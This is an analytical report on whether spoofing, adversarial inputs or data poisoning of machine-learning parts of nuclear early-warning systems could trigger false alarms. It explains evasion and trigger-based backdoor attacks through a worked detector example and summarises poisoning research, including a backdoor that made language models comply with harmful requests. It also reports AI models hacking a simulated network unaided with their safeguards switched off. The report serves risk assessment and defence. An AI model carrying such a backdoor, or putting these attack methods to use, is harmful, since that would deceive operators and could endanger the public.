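# Could spoofing or poisoning AI early-warning systems trigger nuclear false alarms?

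## How nuclear early warning works and where machine learning enters it

Nuclear early warning consists of the satellites, radars and processing centres that detect missile launches and assess whether they amount to an attack. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. Warning centres also draw on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the wider collection of information for leaders about what an adversary is doing. Computers have sorted this data since the Cold War, but machine learning, in which software derives its decision rules from examples, is more recent. It has raised the concern that an attacker might make such software report an attack that is not happening, and that a nuclear-armed government might act on the report.

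A false alarm is any warning of an attack when there is none, whether a fault, a natural event or deception caused it. The worry here, that deception could cause one, depends on four premises.

1. Machine learning is in the warning chain, or soon will be, at a point where its output affects what commanders hear.
2. An attacker can fool it, either through what the sensors take in or through the data from which the software learned.
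3. The operators, commanders and leaders who receive the false output would believe it.
4. A believed alarm could lead to a launch.

All four conditions have to hold, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them. A laboratory demonstration that makes a classifier mislabel a photograph is evidence only about whether an attacker can fool the software. A Cold War false alarm caused by a faulty component is evidence about whether people believe a false warning and whether they launch in response, but not about machine learning. Public documents can partly settle whether machine learning is in the warning chain, since that is a question of engineering and procurement.

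### From launch to president

If Russia launched an intercontinental missile at the United States from a silo, infrared sensors on US satellites would detect the heat of its engines while they were still burning. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026), expects the first indication to come from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). An older constellation, the Defense Support Program, also detected launches until September 2026, when the Space Force retired the constellation's last two satellites (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026).

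The missile then climbs into the view of ground radars. Those at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England cover the short polar routes, and radars in Massachusetts and California cover launches from submarines. Computers can use the radar track to work out where the missile is heading. Under the US rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, should confirm an attack warning. Because one detects hot gas and the other a reflected radio pulse, a single natural cause or trick will seldom set off both. The rule is not absolute. Hays remarks that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and radar cover to the south has been thin since the United States closed sites in Texas and Georgia.

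Processing centres combine data from several sensors into one assessment, a step known as sensor fusion, and operators judge the result. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026), a summary of a redacted US Strategic Command document, says that the joint US–Canadian command NORAD has a leading part in this. It also describes a doctrine of "assured" warning for attacks within one region, which accepts possible false warnings in exchange for time to alert people. A faked regional attack would presumably need to be less convincing to trigger a warning than a faked intercontinental one.

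If the assessment holds up, the military convenes a series of secure conferences. In the early ones, officials weigh the warning data. They hold a missile attack conference as the evidence of an attack grows stronger, and a final conference to oversee the sending of orders. Only the president can order a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers describe the possible attack to the president, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation.

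All of these steps have to happen while the missile is in flight. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for hypersonic weapons and for missiles launched from submarines or from within the region. Estimates of how the half hour divides among the steps are unofficial. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, stresses how much of it is taken up by establishing that an attack is under way. The title of New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch*, an article on an account by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, puts the president's share at six minutes, which is at most an order-of-magnitude estimate.

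The time pressure comes from launch under attack, the option of firing nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. Hays uses that term only for a launch after the first detonations and calls the earlier one launch on tactical warning. He adds that Washington is deliberately vague about its real intention. A government that planned to wait for the explosions would not need to decide based on sensor data.

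Russia also pairs warning satellites with ground radars, and it inherited from the Soviet Union a version of the dead hand, a system that would order or enable nuclear retaliation with little or no human decision once it determined that an attack had occurred. China is still building its early-warning network. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists over-the-horizon radars, warning satellites and radars against low-flying cruise missiles, several only allegedly in development. China's nuclear orders would most likely go from the Central Military Commission directly to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that handle conventional campaigns. Much of this information comes from secondary sources, some of them American. Beijing publishes principles, such as its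 pledge of no first use, but few operational details.

### Four routes to the same false report

Even without enemy interference, a failed component or sunlight reflecting off high cloud at certain angles could make a warning centre's screen show missile launches that aren't happening.

Spoofing means feeding false signals or data to a sensor or its software so that it reports something untrue. An attacker might, for example, transmit radio pulses that imitate a warhead's echo. The radar would measure those pulses correctly, and its software would then report an object, whether or not it used machine learning.

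An evasion attack targets the trained model itself. The attacker alters an input, sometimes only slightly, so that the model misclassifies it, even where a person or a simpler program would not. Engineers call such an input adversarial.

Data poisoning happens earlier, perhaps by years. The attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later makes the errors the attacker wants. If those errors appear only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, the model has a backdoor, and it may pass every test that lacks the trigger.

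Faults and spoofed sensors threatened warning systems long before machine learning was involved. Evasion attacks and poisoning, in the sense used here, require a learned model. A warning chain without machine learning can still raise a false alarm, but not through these two newer kinds of attack.

Faking an attack also differs from hiding one in method and motive. An attacker hiding a launch has to make the software dismiss a real signal, while one faking a launch has to make it accept a false signal and then produce matching readings on the other sensors. A government about to strike first would want concealment. Faking an attack that appeared to be its own would only invite retaliation, so fakery would better suit a third party hoping to set two nuclear powers against each other, or a rival that wanted to discredit the warning system rather than start a war.

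### Written rules and learned models

Vladislav Chernavskikh notes in a SIPRI background paper (2024) that the United States and the Soviet Union both used rule-based software in NC3 during the Cold War. Missile warning still relies on such software to identify a launch, calculate the trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. A simplified rule might flag any hot spot that rises above a set speed for a set number of seconds. An engineer can read such a rule and test how it behaves near those thresholds, but someone has to revise the rules whenever a new missile or a new kind of clutter appears.

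A learned model is instead trained on a large set of examples, which adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the expected ones. It can pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, which also makes those patterns hard to inspect. Rule-based software can be deceived too, because an attacker who knows a rule can try to satisfy it. Machine learning adds a boundary between "missile" and "not missile" that no engineer specified, and a training set that someone could corrupt.

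New software in a warning centre does not necessarily use machine learning. In 2025 the U.S. Space Force accepted a second delivery of FORGE, its new ground system for processing missile-warning data. *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*, a Space Force announcement, promises more automation and stronger cyber defence, but rule-based programs can provide both.

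### The missile-track filter

The clearest documented use of machine learning in US missile warning is to filter out false alarms. According to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That works out to a potential event every six or seven minutes, and perhaps five or six real ones a month. More sensitive sensors add to the load because they register more things that are not missiles.

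The defence contractor Northrop Grumman took on the job of building False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, software to filter out these false tracks. It is trained on archived SBIRS tracks, real and false, and weighs dozens of features of each new track, such as speed, motion and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, Sodders reports, it could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives 70 per cent. At those rates, operators would still see between 1,300 and 2,000 false tracks a month.

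The perfect record on real events may rest on few cases. Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the mix matched the monthly traffic, only about 83 were, and missing none of 83 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of 3 or 4 per cent.

Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that reach operators, which suggests that some would never appear on a screen. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, in January 2024 that the software would mark a doubtful track and still present it to "the human in the loop", a term for a person who must approve an action before a system carries it out. The difference matters for concealment because operators cannot overrule the software's rejection of a track they never see.

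The filter is a rather awkward target for someone trying to fake an attack, because its purpose is to discard tracks. Getting a phantom missile past it would only add one more false track to the thousands that operators already face without the filter, and the radars would still have to agree. The danger is that operators who come to rely on the filter may trust whatever it lets through. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

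The Space Force planned to accept the software into operation by early 2025, but public material does not make clear whether it did. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a November 2026 article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the system as it stood in 2024 and still qualifies its benefits with "if successful".

Machine learning might also reduce false alarms. Agahi describes one system that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and another that would look for odd patterns in sensor readings to catch a failing sensor before anyone mistook its output for an attack. Technical failures caused several past false alarms, so the second system would address a known weakness. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and give more people more time to confer. Saalman cites a scholar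 at Dalian Maritime University in China who wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. If these claims hold, a warning system without machine learning also carries risk, and a fair assessment should compare the flaws of both kinds of system.

### A request for fused intelligence

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a September 2026 request to industry, describes a more ambitious project. The unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, wants software that combines radar and other sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. The software must produce results within 5 seconds of receiving data, with a goal of 2 seconds. Its outputs must include confidence scores, transparent reasoning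 and a record of data sources. They would go to operators' screens and directly into automated command-and-control workflows. The alerts may support an analyst who takes part in each decision, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process.

The request does not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear launch decisions. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, treats it as a missile-defence project. The latency limit fits that reading, because three seconds matter to a crew choosing which interceptor to fire but hardly matter in a half-hour warning chain. Responses were due on 24 September, so the document is evidence of what the Pentagon wants, not of anything in service. Its security requirements cover known software vulnerabilities, access controls and the protection of classified data. Vendors must also document their training data, which would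 help against poisoning, but the requirements include no test against inputs designed to deceive the model.

Missile defence is nonetheless closely tied to nuclear warning because the two share equipment, including the upgraded early-warning radars. A model bought to guide interceptors may therefore process the same data used in an attack assessment. Pressure to use AI in missile defence is growing. Senior officers see a key role for it in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

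### How far adoption has gone

Chernavskikh gives several reasons to expect slow adoption in the nuclear field. Advanced models produce confident errors, and their size makes it hard to trace how an input led to an output. They are vulnerable to poisoning and manipulated inputs, and old military systems would need extensive modification to use them. Training data is also scarce, because there have been few nuclear crises and even fewer uses of nuclear weapons. Some experts he cites therefore expect states to keep using rule-based software for nuclear tasks, and researchers at Russia's defence ministry have named opacity and poor robustness as major constraints on AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces. Models have improved greatly since his paper was published in September 2024, but those improvements don't make up for the lack of real attacks to train on.

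He also describes the use of machine learning outside the core of the system. Rhombus Power, a US company, says it has alerted government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. This is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance work, upstream of any warning centre, but such a forecast could influence how an officer interprets an ambiguous heat signature an hour later.

Saalman looked for AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States. Her summary lists "early warning platforms" among the Chinese systems with AI, but the contract behind that entry, which the Chinese military reportedly awarded in 2020, is for a platform that warns of cyber threats, not missiles. Other Chinese work is closer to missile warning. A state aerospace company has worked since 2015 on deep learning for target recognition and on combining data from several radars, and the Air Force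 Early Warning Academy has researched how to predict the course of hypersonic gliders. Neither is evidence that China's operational missile warning uses a learned model. In India, she found AI in missile production, aircraft and surveillance, but officials would not discuss the nuclear side.

The American record is the fullest, covering bomber maintenance, warhead stockpile management and a list of communications systems that the Air Force considers candidates for AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that the gap remained. He also repeated the standing US pledge of human control.

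Public evidence supports a modest form of the first premise. Machine learning has reached the edges of the US warning chain, in a filter for satellite tracks that was at least close to entering service and in the surrounding intelligence work, and the Pentagon is looking to buy more. No public document shows a learned model in use at the step where officers declare that an attack is under way. Secrecy makes this lack of evidence less conclusive for the United States, and much less so for Russia and China.

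Hays describes how AI could enter nuclear warning without anyone deciding to put it there. SBIRS is formally certified for its nuclear role, after a rigorous process meant to exclude ambiguity and error. Commercial data, AI tools and newer constellations of many cheaper satellites may contribute to warning without this certification, and the rules for certifying systems that combine them lag behind their deployment. A model with no official place in NC3 could still shape what the president's advisers report in the conference.

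## Can the software be fooled by spoofed inputs or poisoned data?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers make learned models fail and how engineers can stop them. Researchers have fooled image classifiers, language models and weather forecasting models, but they have not published an attack on a nuclear warning system. Governments may have run such tests in secret. Outsiders have to judge from the published cases how well the same methods would work on missile warning systems.

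### How small changes add up

A hypothetical detector shows how evasion works. It takes in 1,000 numbers, such as the brightness of 1,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. It adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. A quiet scene scores −1.5, so it raises no alarm.

An attacker now shifts every pixel by 0.02, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the score, so a thousand of them add 2.0. The score rises to 0.5 and the alarm goes off, although each pixel has changed by only a fiftieth of its range.

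Natural noise would almost never do this. If the shifts of 0.02 went up or down at random, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.06. Engineers could feed the detector random disturbances of that size for years without a false alarm, and reasonably conclude that it was reliable. The attacker succeeds by coordinating the shifts, which then add up in proportion to the number of inputs rather than its square root. An attacker can therefore move the score further in models with many inputs.

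Coordinating small changes requires control of many inputs. An attacker who shifts only 100 of the 1,000 inputs by 0.02 each adds 0.2 to the score, which leaves it at −1.3. Setting off the alarm with those 100 would take shifts of more than 0.15 each, which are easier to notice. The attacker also needs to know the model, or at least the signs of most of its weights. Guessing the signs at random works no better than adding random noise. With shifts of 0.02 to all 1,000 inputs, at least 876 guesses would have to be right to set off the alarm.

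Modern models are more complicated than a weighted sum, but most behave roughly like one when their inputs change only slightly. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore calculate which way to change each input. An attacker without a copy can train a substitute on similar data and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the original. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) cite research on such attacks to argue that even a well-protected model can be vulnerable.

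Evasion attacks also work in the physical world. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes examples of stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed-limit signs and glasses that made it misidentify the wearer. Those attackers could alter an object close to the camera. To fake a launch, an attacker would have to produce heat that a warning satellite could detect from thousands of kilometres away.

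The Space Force's missile-track filter would probably be harder to evade than an image classifier because it has only dozens of inputs. With fifty inputs and the invented detector's weights, an attacker would gain only 0.1. This comparison is rough, because a model with few inputs usually puts more weight on each. But speed, motion and altitude also constrain one another, so an attacker could not adjust them independently, as they could pixels.

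### Corrupting what a model learns

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training set may not need to control many of its inputs. The attacker picks a trigger, a pattern that almost never occurs naturally, inserts it into quiet scenes and labels those scenes "missile". During training, the model can fit these examples most easily by giving the trigger a large weight.

In the invented detector, the trigger could be a 1,001st input that is zero in every ordinary scene and has a weight of 2 from the poisoned training. Tests on clean data would give the same scores as before. If the attacker later sets that input to 1, the quiet scene's score jumps from −1.5 to 0.5. The attacker therefore needs access first to the training data and later, perhaps years later, to one of the model's inputs. Cruder poisoning, which mislabels many examples and uses no trigger, requires access only to the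 training data, but it is more likely to show up as lower accuracy in testing.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. This was long reassuring, because for the largest models that would be an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

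Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

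Gibberish on a warning officer's screen would look like a malfunction. A false report of launch preparations would have to be coherent and fit the other evidence, which makes it harder to plant, and the team did not try to plant one. In smaller experiments, the team did produce backdoors with more specific effects. One trigger made a model switch from English to German, and another made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

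These results matter more for tools that read intelligence reports than for infrared detectors. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 pages. An infrared detector learns from its owner's satellite recordings, which outsiders cannot normally add to, and nobody has shown that a figure measured on language models applies to it. The software requested by the Defense Innovation Unit, which would combine sensor data with classified reports, is closer to what the study tested. If a vendor built it on a general-purpose language model, it would inherit any backdoor in that model, and restricting access to the classified network would not remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that developers often buy the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, though they add that how feasible this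 is has been studied less.

An adversary can poison data without touching a computer. Geist and Lohn count careful behaviour that sets a false precedent as one way to tamper with training data. Missile warning is unusually vulnerable to this because every missile a country tests may end up in its rivals' archives. But the method is better suited to hiding a real attack than to faking one. The launches in those archives were not nuclear attacks, so a state that staged more of them would mostly teach the model that such launches are harmless.

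### Storms that were not coming

Weather forecasting offers the closest public analogue to a faked missile attack. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) made GenCast, a Google AI weather model, predict extreme events that were not coming. GenCast takes in more than 5 million values for recent temperature, wind, pressure and other atmospheric conditions on a worldwide grid of 65,160 points. Weather agencies fill in such grids from satellite, balloon, ship and ground station observations through a process called data assimilation.

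The researchers randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a time in 2022 for each. They then calculated small changes to the grid, two days before that time, that would push the forecast for that place towards extreme wind, heat or rain. The largest changes they allowed raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6°C and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 millimetres. They also hid real disasters, for instance by shifting the forecast path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, attempts to detect the tampering succeeded less than 3.1 per cent of the time.

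They summarise the attack as altering less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, comparable to tampering with the data from a single satellite. However, the experiments limited the size of the changes, not the number of values changed. As with the invented detector, the attack could make small changes to many inputs at once, here millions of values across the whole grid instead of a thousand. The added noise could not exceed 0.25 per cent of the normal spread of errors in a short-range forecast. On average, about 0.08 per cent was enough for extreme heat or wind, and less than 0.05 per cent for extreme rain.

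The attackers knew the model completely and could change values anywhere in the grid, the same two advantages that the invented detector's attacker needed. Complete knowledge is realistic in meteorology because developers usually publish their models. Access to the whole grid is less realistic. The attackers made their changes after assimilation, whereas someone in control of one satellite would have to get the changes through that process intact. A small error at the start of a forecast can also grow as the model runs forward in steps, while a missile detector mostly classifies its current input.

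Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of such models unless forecasters can fully trust the data sources. Missile warning is closer to that standard than weather forecasting, which draws on nearly a hundred satellites run by countries with conflicting interests. US missile warning relies mainly on American satellites and on radars on American or allied soil. That advantage would shrink if it relied more on commercial data.

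### Secrecy, physics and robust training

The debate about deception and nuclear AI predates most of these experiments. Geist and Lohn describe three RAND workshops in 2017, at which nuclear specialists and AI researchers fell into rough camps. "Complacents" doubted that AI would be good enough at nuclear tasks to matter, and "alarmists" wanted it kept away from them. "Subversionists" thought the outcome depended on an adversary's ability to trick the software, and some researchers thought this weakness was pervasive in machine learning and would last for years. The subversionists did not think deception always made war more likely, because a country that could fool an enemy's launcher-tracking software might feel safer about its own missiles. The most dangerous case in the paper again involves concealment, with an attacker who believes it has found a pattern of launches that the AI will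 judge safe.

Saltini addresses false alarms more directly in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (2024), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a London-based security think tank. She groups poisoning and evasion as integrity attacks, which deceive a system into wrong decisions. If an attacker compromised the intelligence and surveillance tools that feed NC3, she argues, leaders could wrongly perceive an imminent threat. Public evidence places most of the machine learning in use today in those tools. She also writes that even a single tampered data point can cause a false identification, but this depends heavily on the model. In the invented detector, one input would have to change by more than 15 to have that effect, and inputs range only from 0 to 1.

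Secrecy makes a warning model harder for outsiders to attack than a public weather model. Without a copy, an outsider would struggle to work out which way to push each input. A warning centre does not answer test queries from strangers, and training a substitute model requires similar data, which is also classified. Secrecy offers less protection against someone inside a supplier, particularly if one contractor or one pretrained model serves several programmes. Geist and Lohn call it dangerous to presume that an adversary could never obtain the algorithm, and they recommend the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy has its design.

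The physics of the sensors is a stronger obstacle. To fool an infrared satellite through its own optics, an attacker would need a heat source that looked and moved like a rocket plume for as long as a real one burns. Such a source would light up only a small part of the image, so the attacker would be like someone who controls 100 inputs out of 1,000. A radar would normally have to confirm the launch as well. An attacker who altered the data after it left the sensor would avoid these limits, but would first have to break into the system.

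Engineers can also harden the model with adversarial training. They generate the most damaging small changes to inputs they can find, label the altered inputs correctly and train the model on them. This helps against the kinds of change they included, but Saltini notes that resilience frequently requires compromises in performance. The invented detector shows the simplest form of this trade-off. Raising its alarm threshold from 0 to 0.6 would stop the attack that reached 0.5, but the detector would also miss a real but faint launch that scored 0.4. A warning centre needs to catch that launch, so it has less room to trade sensitivity for robustness than a spam filter does. Vassilev and colleagues list such trade-offs and theoretical limits on robustness among the field's key challenges, and they caution that the widely used defences have limitations.

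The natural defence against poisoning is provenance, a record of where each training example came from and who has handled it. Good records would make it much harder to slip a forged track into an archive. They would not expose a false precedent based on a real launch, because the satellite did record that launch on that date.

Synthetic data poses a similar problem. Geist and Lohn suggest that simulations, war games and exercises might partly make up for the lack of real attacks to learn from. A model trained on simulated attacks learns what the simulator's programmers think an attack looks like. Anyone who tampered with the simulator could change what the model learns, and the provenance record would still correctly list the approved simulator as the source. The shortage of real attacks also makes it hard to check whether a hardened model has become worse at recognising one.

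A learned model needs regular updates because rivals field new missiles. Each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data and makes earlier test results less relevant. But the language-model experiments suggest that retraining on clean data can weaken a backdoor.

### How much a closed network protects

Several of these defences assume that the attacker cannot get into the network where the model runs or the one where engineers build it. Military warning networks are separate from the public internet, which keeps out most casual intruders. But recent AI models have made it easier to exploit a foothold in a network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed, without human help.

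The network, called Zero Energy, imitated a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

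The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and responding, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users. The models had no internet access.

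Because the AI models in the test started with what amounted to a foothold, the test is weak evidence of whether a model could cross the gap between the internet and an isolated military network. It is more relevant to the ordinary office networks of suppliers, where engineers may store training data and build models long before anything reaches a warning centre. An undetected intruder there could poison a dataset, or copy a model and so gain the knowledge that an evasion attack requires.

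An attacker who broke into the warning centre itself would not need to fool a model. Geist and Lohn observe that a hacker could alter data at a system's inputs, at its outputs or on the way to the display. An attacker with that much access could put a false launch on the centre's screens even if the centre used no machine learning.

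## Would a false warning be believed?

Even if a false launch appeared on a warning centre's screens, the officers watching would still have to believe it. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle should show no missile, and officers who know how often the equipment errs should doubt what they see. Machine learning could weaken both checks. If both sensors rely on the same model, its mistakes can affect both, and officers used to reliable software may stop questioning it.

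### What a second alarm is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much the credibility of an alarm depends on the sensors being independent. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a country has an infrared channel and a radar channel. Each detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the country should expect one attack and about 100 false alarms from the infrared channel. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an infrared alarm is real, before anyone has checked the radar, is therefore about 1 in 101, or roughly 1 per cent.

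If the radar has had time to detect the missiles and shows none, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. If the radar raises an alarm too, the chance depends on how often both channels give a false alarm on the same day. If the channels are independent, this would happen on one day in a million (1,000 × 1,000), or 0.1 times in 100,000 days. Both would detect a real attack 98 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.99). The chance that two alarms signal a real attack is therefore 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent.

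Now suppose that engineers run both channels through one learned model, or train two models on one dataset, and that as a result 10 per cent of the infrared channel's false alarms also appear on the radar channel. Both channels then raise a false alarm together about ten times in 100,000 days, and the chance of attack when both raise an alarm is only about 9 per cent. Operators who assume that the channels are independent will still put it at 91 per cent.

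| What the operators see | Real attacks in 100,000 days | False alarms in 100,000 days | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on one channel | 0.99 | 100 | about 1% |
| Alarms on two independent channels | 0.98 | 0.1 | about 91% |
| Alarms on two channels with 10% overlap | 0.98 | 10.1 | about 9% |

Testing each channel separately would not reveal shared errors, because each would still detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Even if only 1 per cent of false alarms have a cause that affects both channels, two alarms mean just a 47 per cent chance of a real attack. The chance is the same if the channels' own errors coincide only by chance but an attacker triggers false alarms in both on 1 day in 100,000.

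An attacker could also choose the timing, and would wait for a crisis because leaders would then be right to take a warning more seriously. If a crisis raised the chance of a real attack to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would raise it to roughly 50 per cent, and two alarms would raise it to 91 per cent, even with the 10 per cent overlap.

### Keeping the channels separate

In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper for NTI, Hruby and Miller share Hays's hope that AI could give leaders a clearer picture and more time. They cite a report that NORAD was already working with the Defense Innovation Unit on Pathfinder, AI software that combines data from military, commercial and government sensors.

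Some of the designs they describe would weaken the second check, though. If satellites had already observed launch preparations at a site, a warning centre could send an alert on the infrared signal alone, and the radar reading would follow while leaders conferred. For hypersonic missiles, which ground radars detect late, a country might rely on two types of satellite sensor and no radar. The two types could still measure different physical signals, but they would be more likely than a satellite and a radar to share software on the ground.

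To preserve dual phenomenology, engineers would have to give each sensor its own detection software, train it on that sensor's own records, and have it produce a result before any data are fused. Operators would see the separate results beside the fused picture, with a plain notice whenever a sensor that should have detected a missile had not. They would also need a line to the radar sites that bypasses the fusion software. The American system had some of these features in 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the warning satellites and the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts. Those posts also received NORAD's analysis, so they could compare two computations. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD.

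*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a later NTI study (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "multi-model rule" to guard against the errors and biases of any one model. Under this rule, several distinct models vote on a warning. It would help less against poisoning if all the models were trained on the same archive, and hardly at all against falsified data that every model receives. The shortage of real attacks increases the poisoning risk because developers will be tempted to train every model on the same simulator, which would then play the role of the shared dataset in the invented example.

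### Four false alarms

The best-known false alarms did not involve machine learning, but they show how people have treated a false warning. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the failure. The usual account, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion.

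At least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without him on board, and crews in the underground Minuteman missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Staff then checked with the radar sites, which had detected no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says low tension with Moscow had made people sceptical from the start, although the National Security Archive describes relations as already worsening.

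This case is the closest of the four to an attacker injecting data. The false attack was designed to look realistic, and it appeared at several command posts at once. Kimball (2019) ranks it among the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age, and Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser at the time, complained of "complacency" about such alerts. A call to the radar sites was enough to expose the error because the false data had entered downstream of the radars. An attacker who also reached the radar data would have removed that check.

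Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater trace the error to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. It did so again on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault.

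Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving data on different attacks. A competent deceiver would avoid the last two signs by choosing a plausible sequence and showing it to every post, as the 1979 simulation had done, so officers would have only the lack of sensor detections to tell them the warning was false.

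Hart and Goldwater concluded from the episode that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machine's error. But GAO, the audit office of Congress, told legislators in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Strategic Air Command had previously told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After the episode, it told him to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds first under most conditions.

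The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 depended more on one man's judgment. Satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more because sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction before ground radars could have detected any missiles. By his own account, the computer rated the warning as highly reliable, and he put the odds of a real attack at about even. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and faulty.

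The false alarm came at a tense time, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and it still went no further, which supports the optimists. The pessimists reply that another officer might have passed the warning on, and that a fake attack of several hundred missiles would have removed Petrov's best reason for thinking the alarm was false.

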